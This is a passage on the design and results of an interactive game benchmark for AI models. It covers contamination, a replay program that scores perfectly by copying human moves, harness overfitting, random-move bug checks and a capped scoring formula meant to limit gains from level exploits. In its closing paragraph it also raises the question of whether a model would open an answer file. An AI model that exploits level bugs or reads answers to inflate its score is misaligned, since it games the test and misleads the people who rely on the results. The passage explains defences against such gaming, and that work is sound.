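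The foundation had good reasons to hide most of the games. Puzzles in an earlier benchmark of the series represented colours by numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names without being given the code, so its training had probably included many such puzzles. Public games also allow the cruder trick of replaying human moves, which the foundation demonstrated by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 this way.

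Developers can overfit to public games without copying moves. Researchers wrote special software to help models play a few of these games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

Hiding a game doesn't remove its bugs. The foundation therefore tested each game with up to a million random moves, to check that luck alone did not beat any level after the introductory one. Random play can still miss an exploit that takes planning, so the scoring formula provides a second defence. If a good human player needs $h$ moves for a level and the model needs $a$, the level score is

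$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 0.01. The cap of 1.15 limits a model that finds a two-move exploit in a 20-move level to a score of about 1.3. Without the cap, it would score 100, enough to outweigh all its other results. The foundation also limits the score for a whole game according to how many levels the model completes.

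When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.50%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% in the second set-up. The winning score in the separate competition for programs that run offline was 72.56%. These scores don't measure whether a model would open an answer file, because the official test doesn't provide one.

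The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar gain for GPT-5.6. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's higher score to the surrounding software (the harness).

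That goes too far, because preserving a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the hidden games, whereas the replay program contains the solutions. But memory clearly affects the result, so comparing two models is fair only if both use the same set-up.
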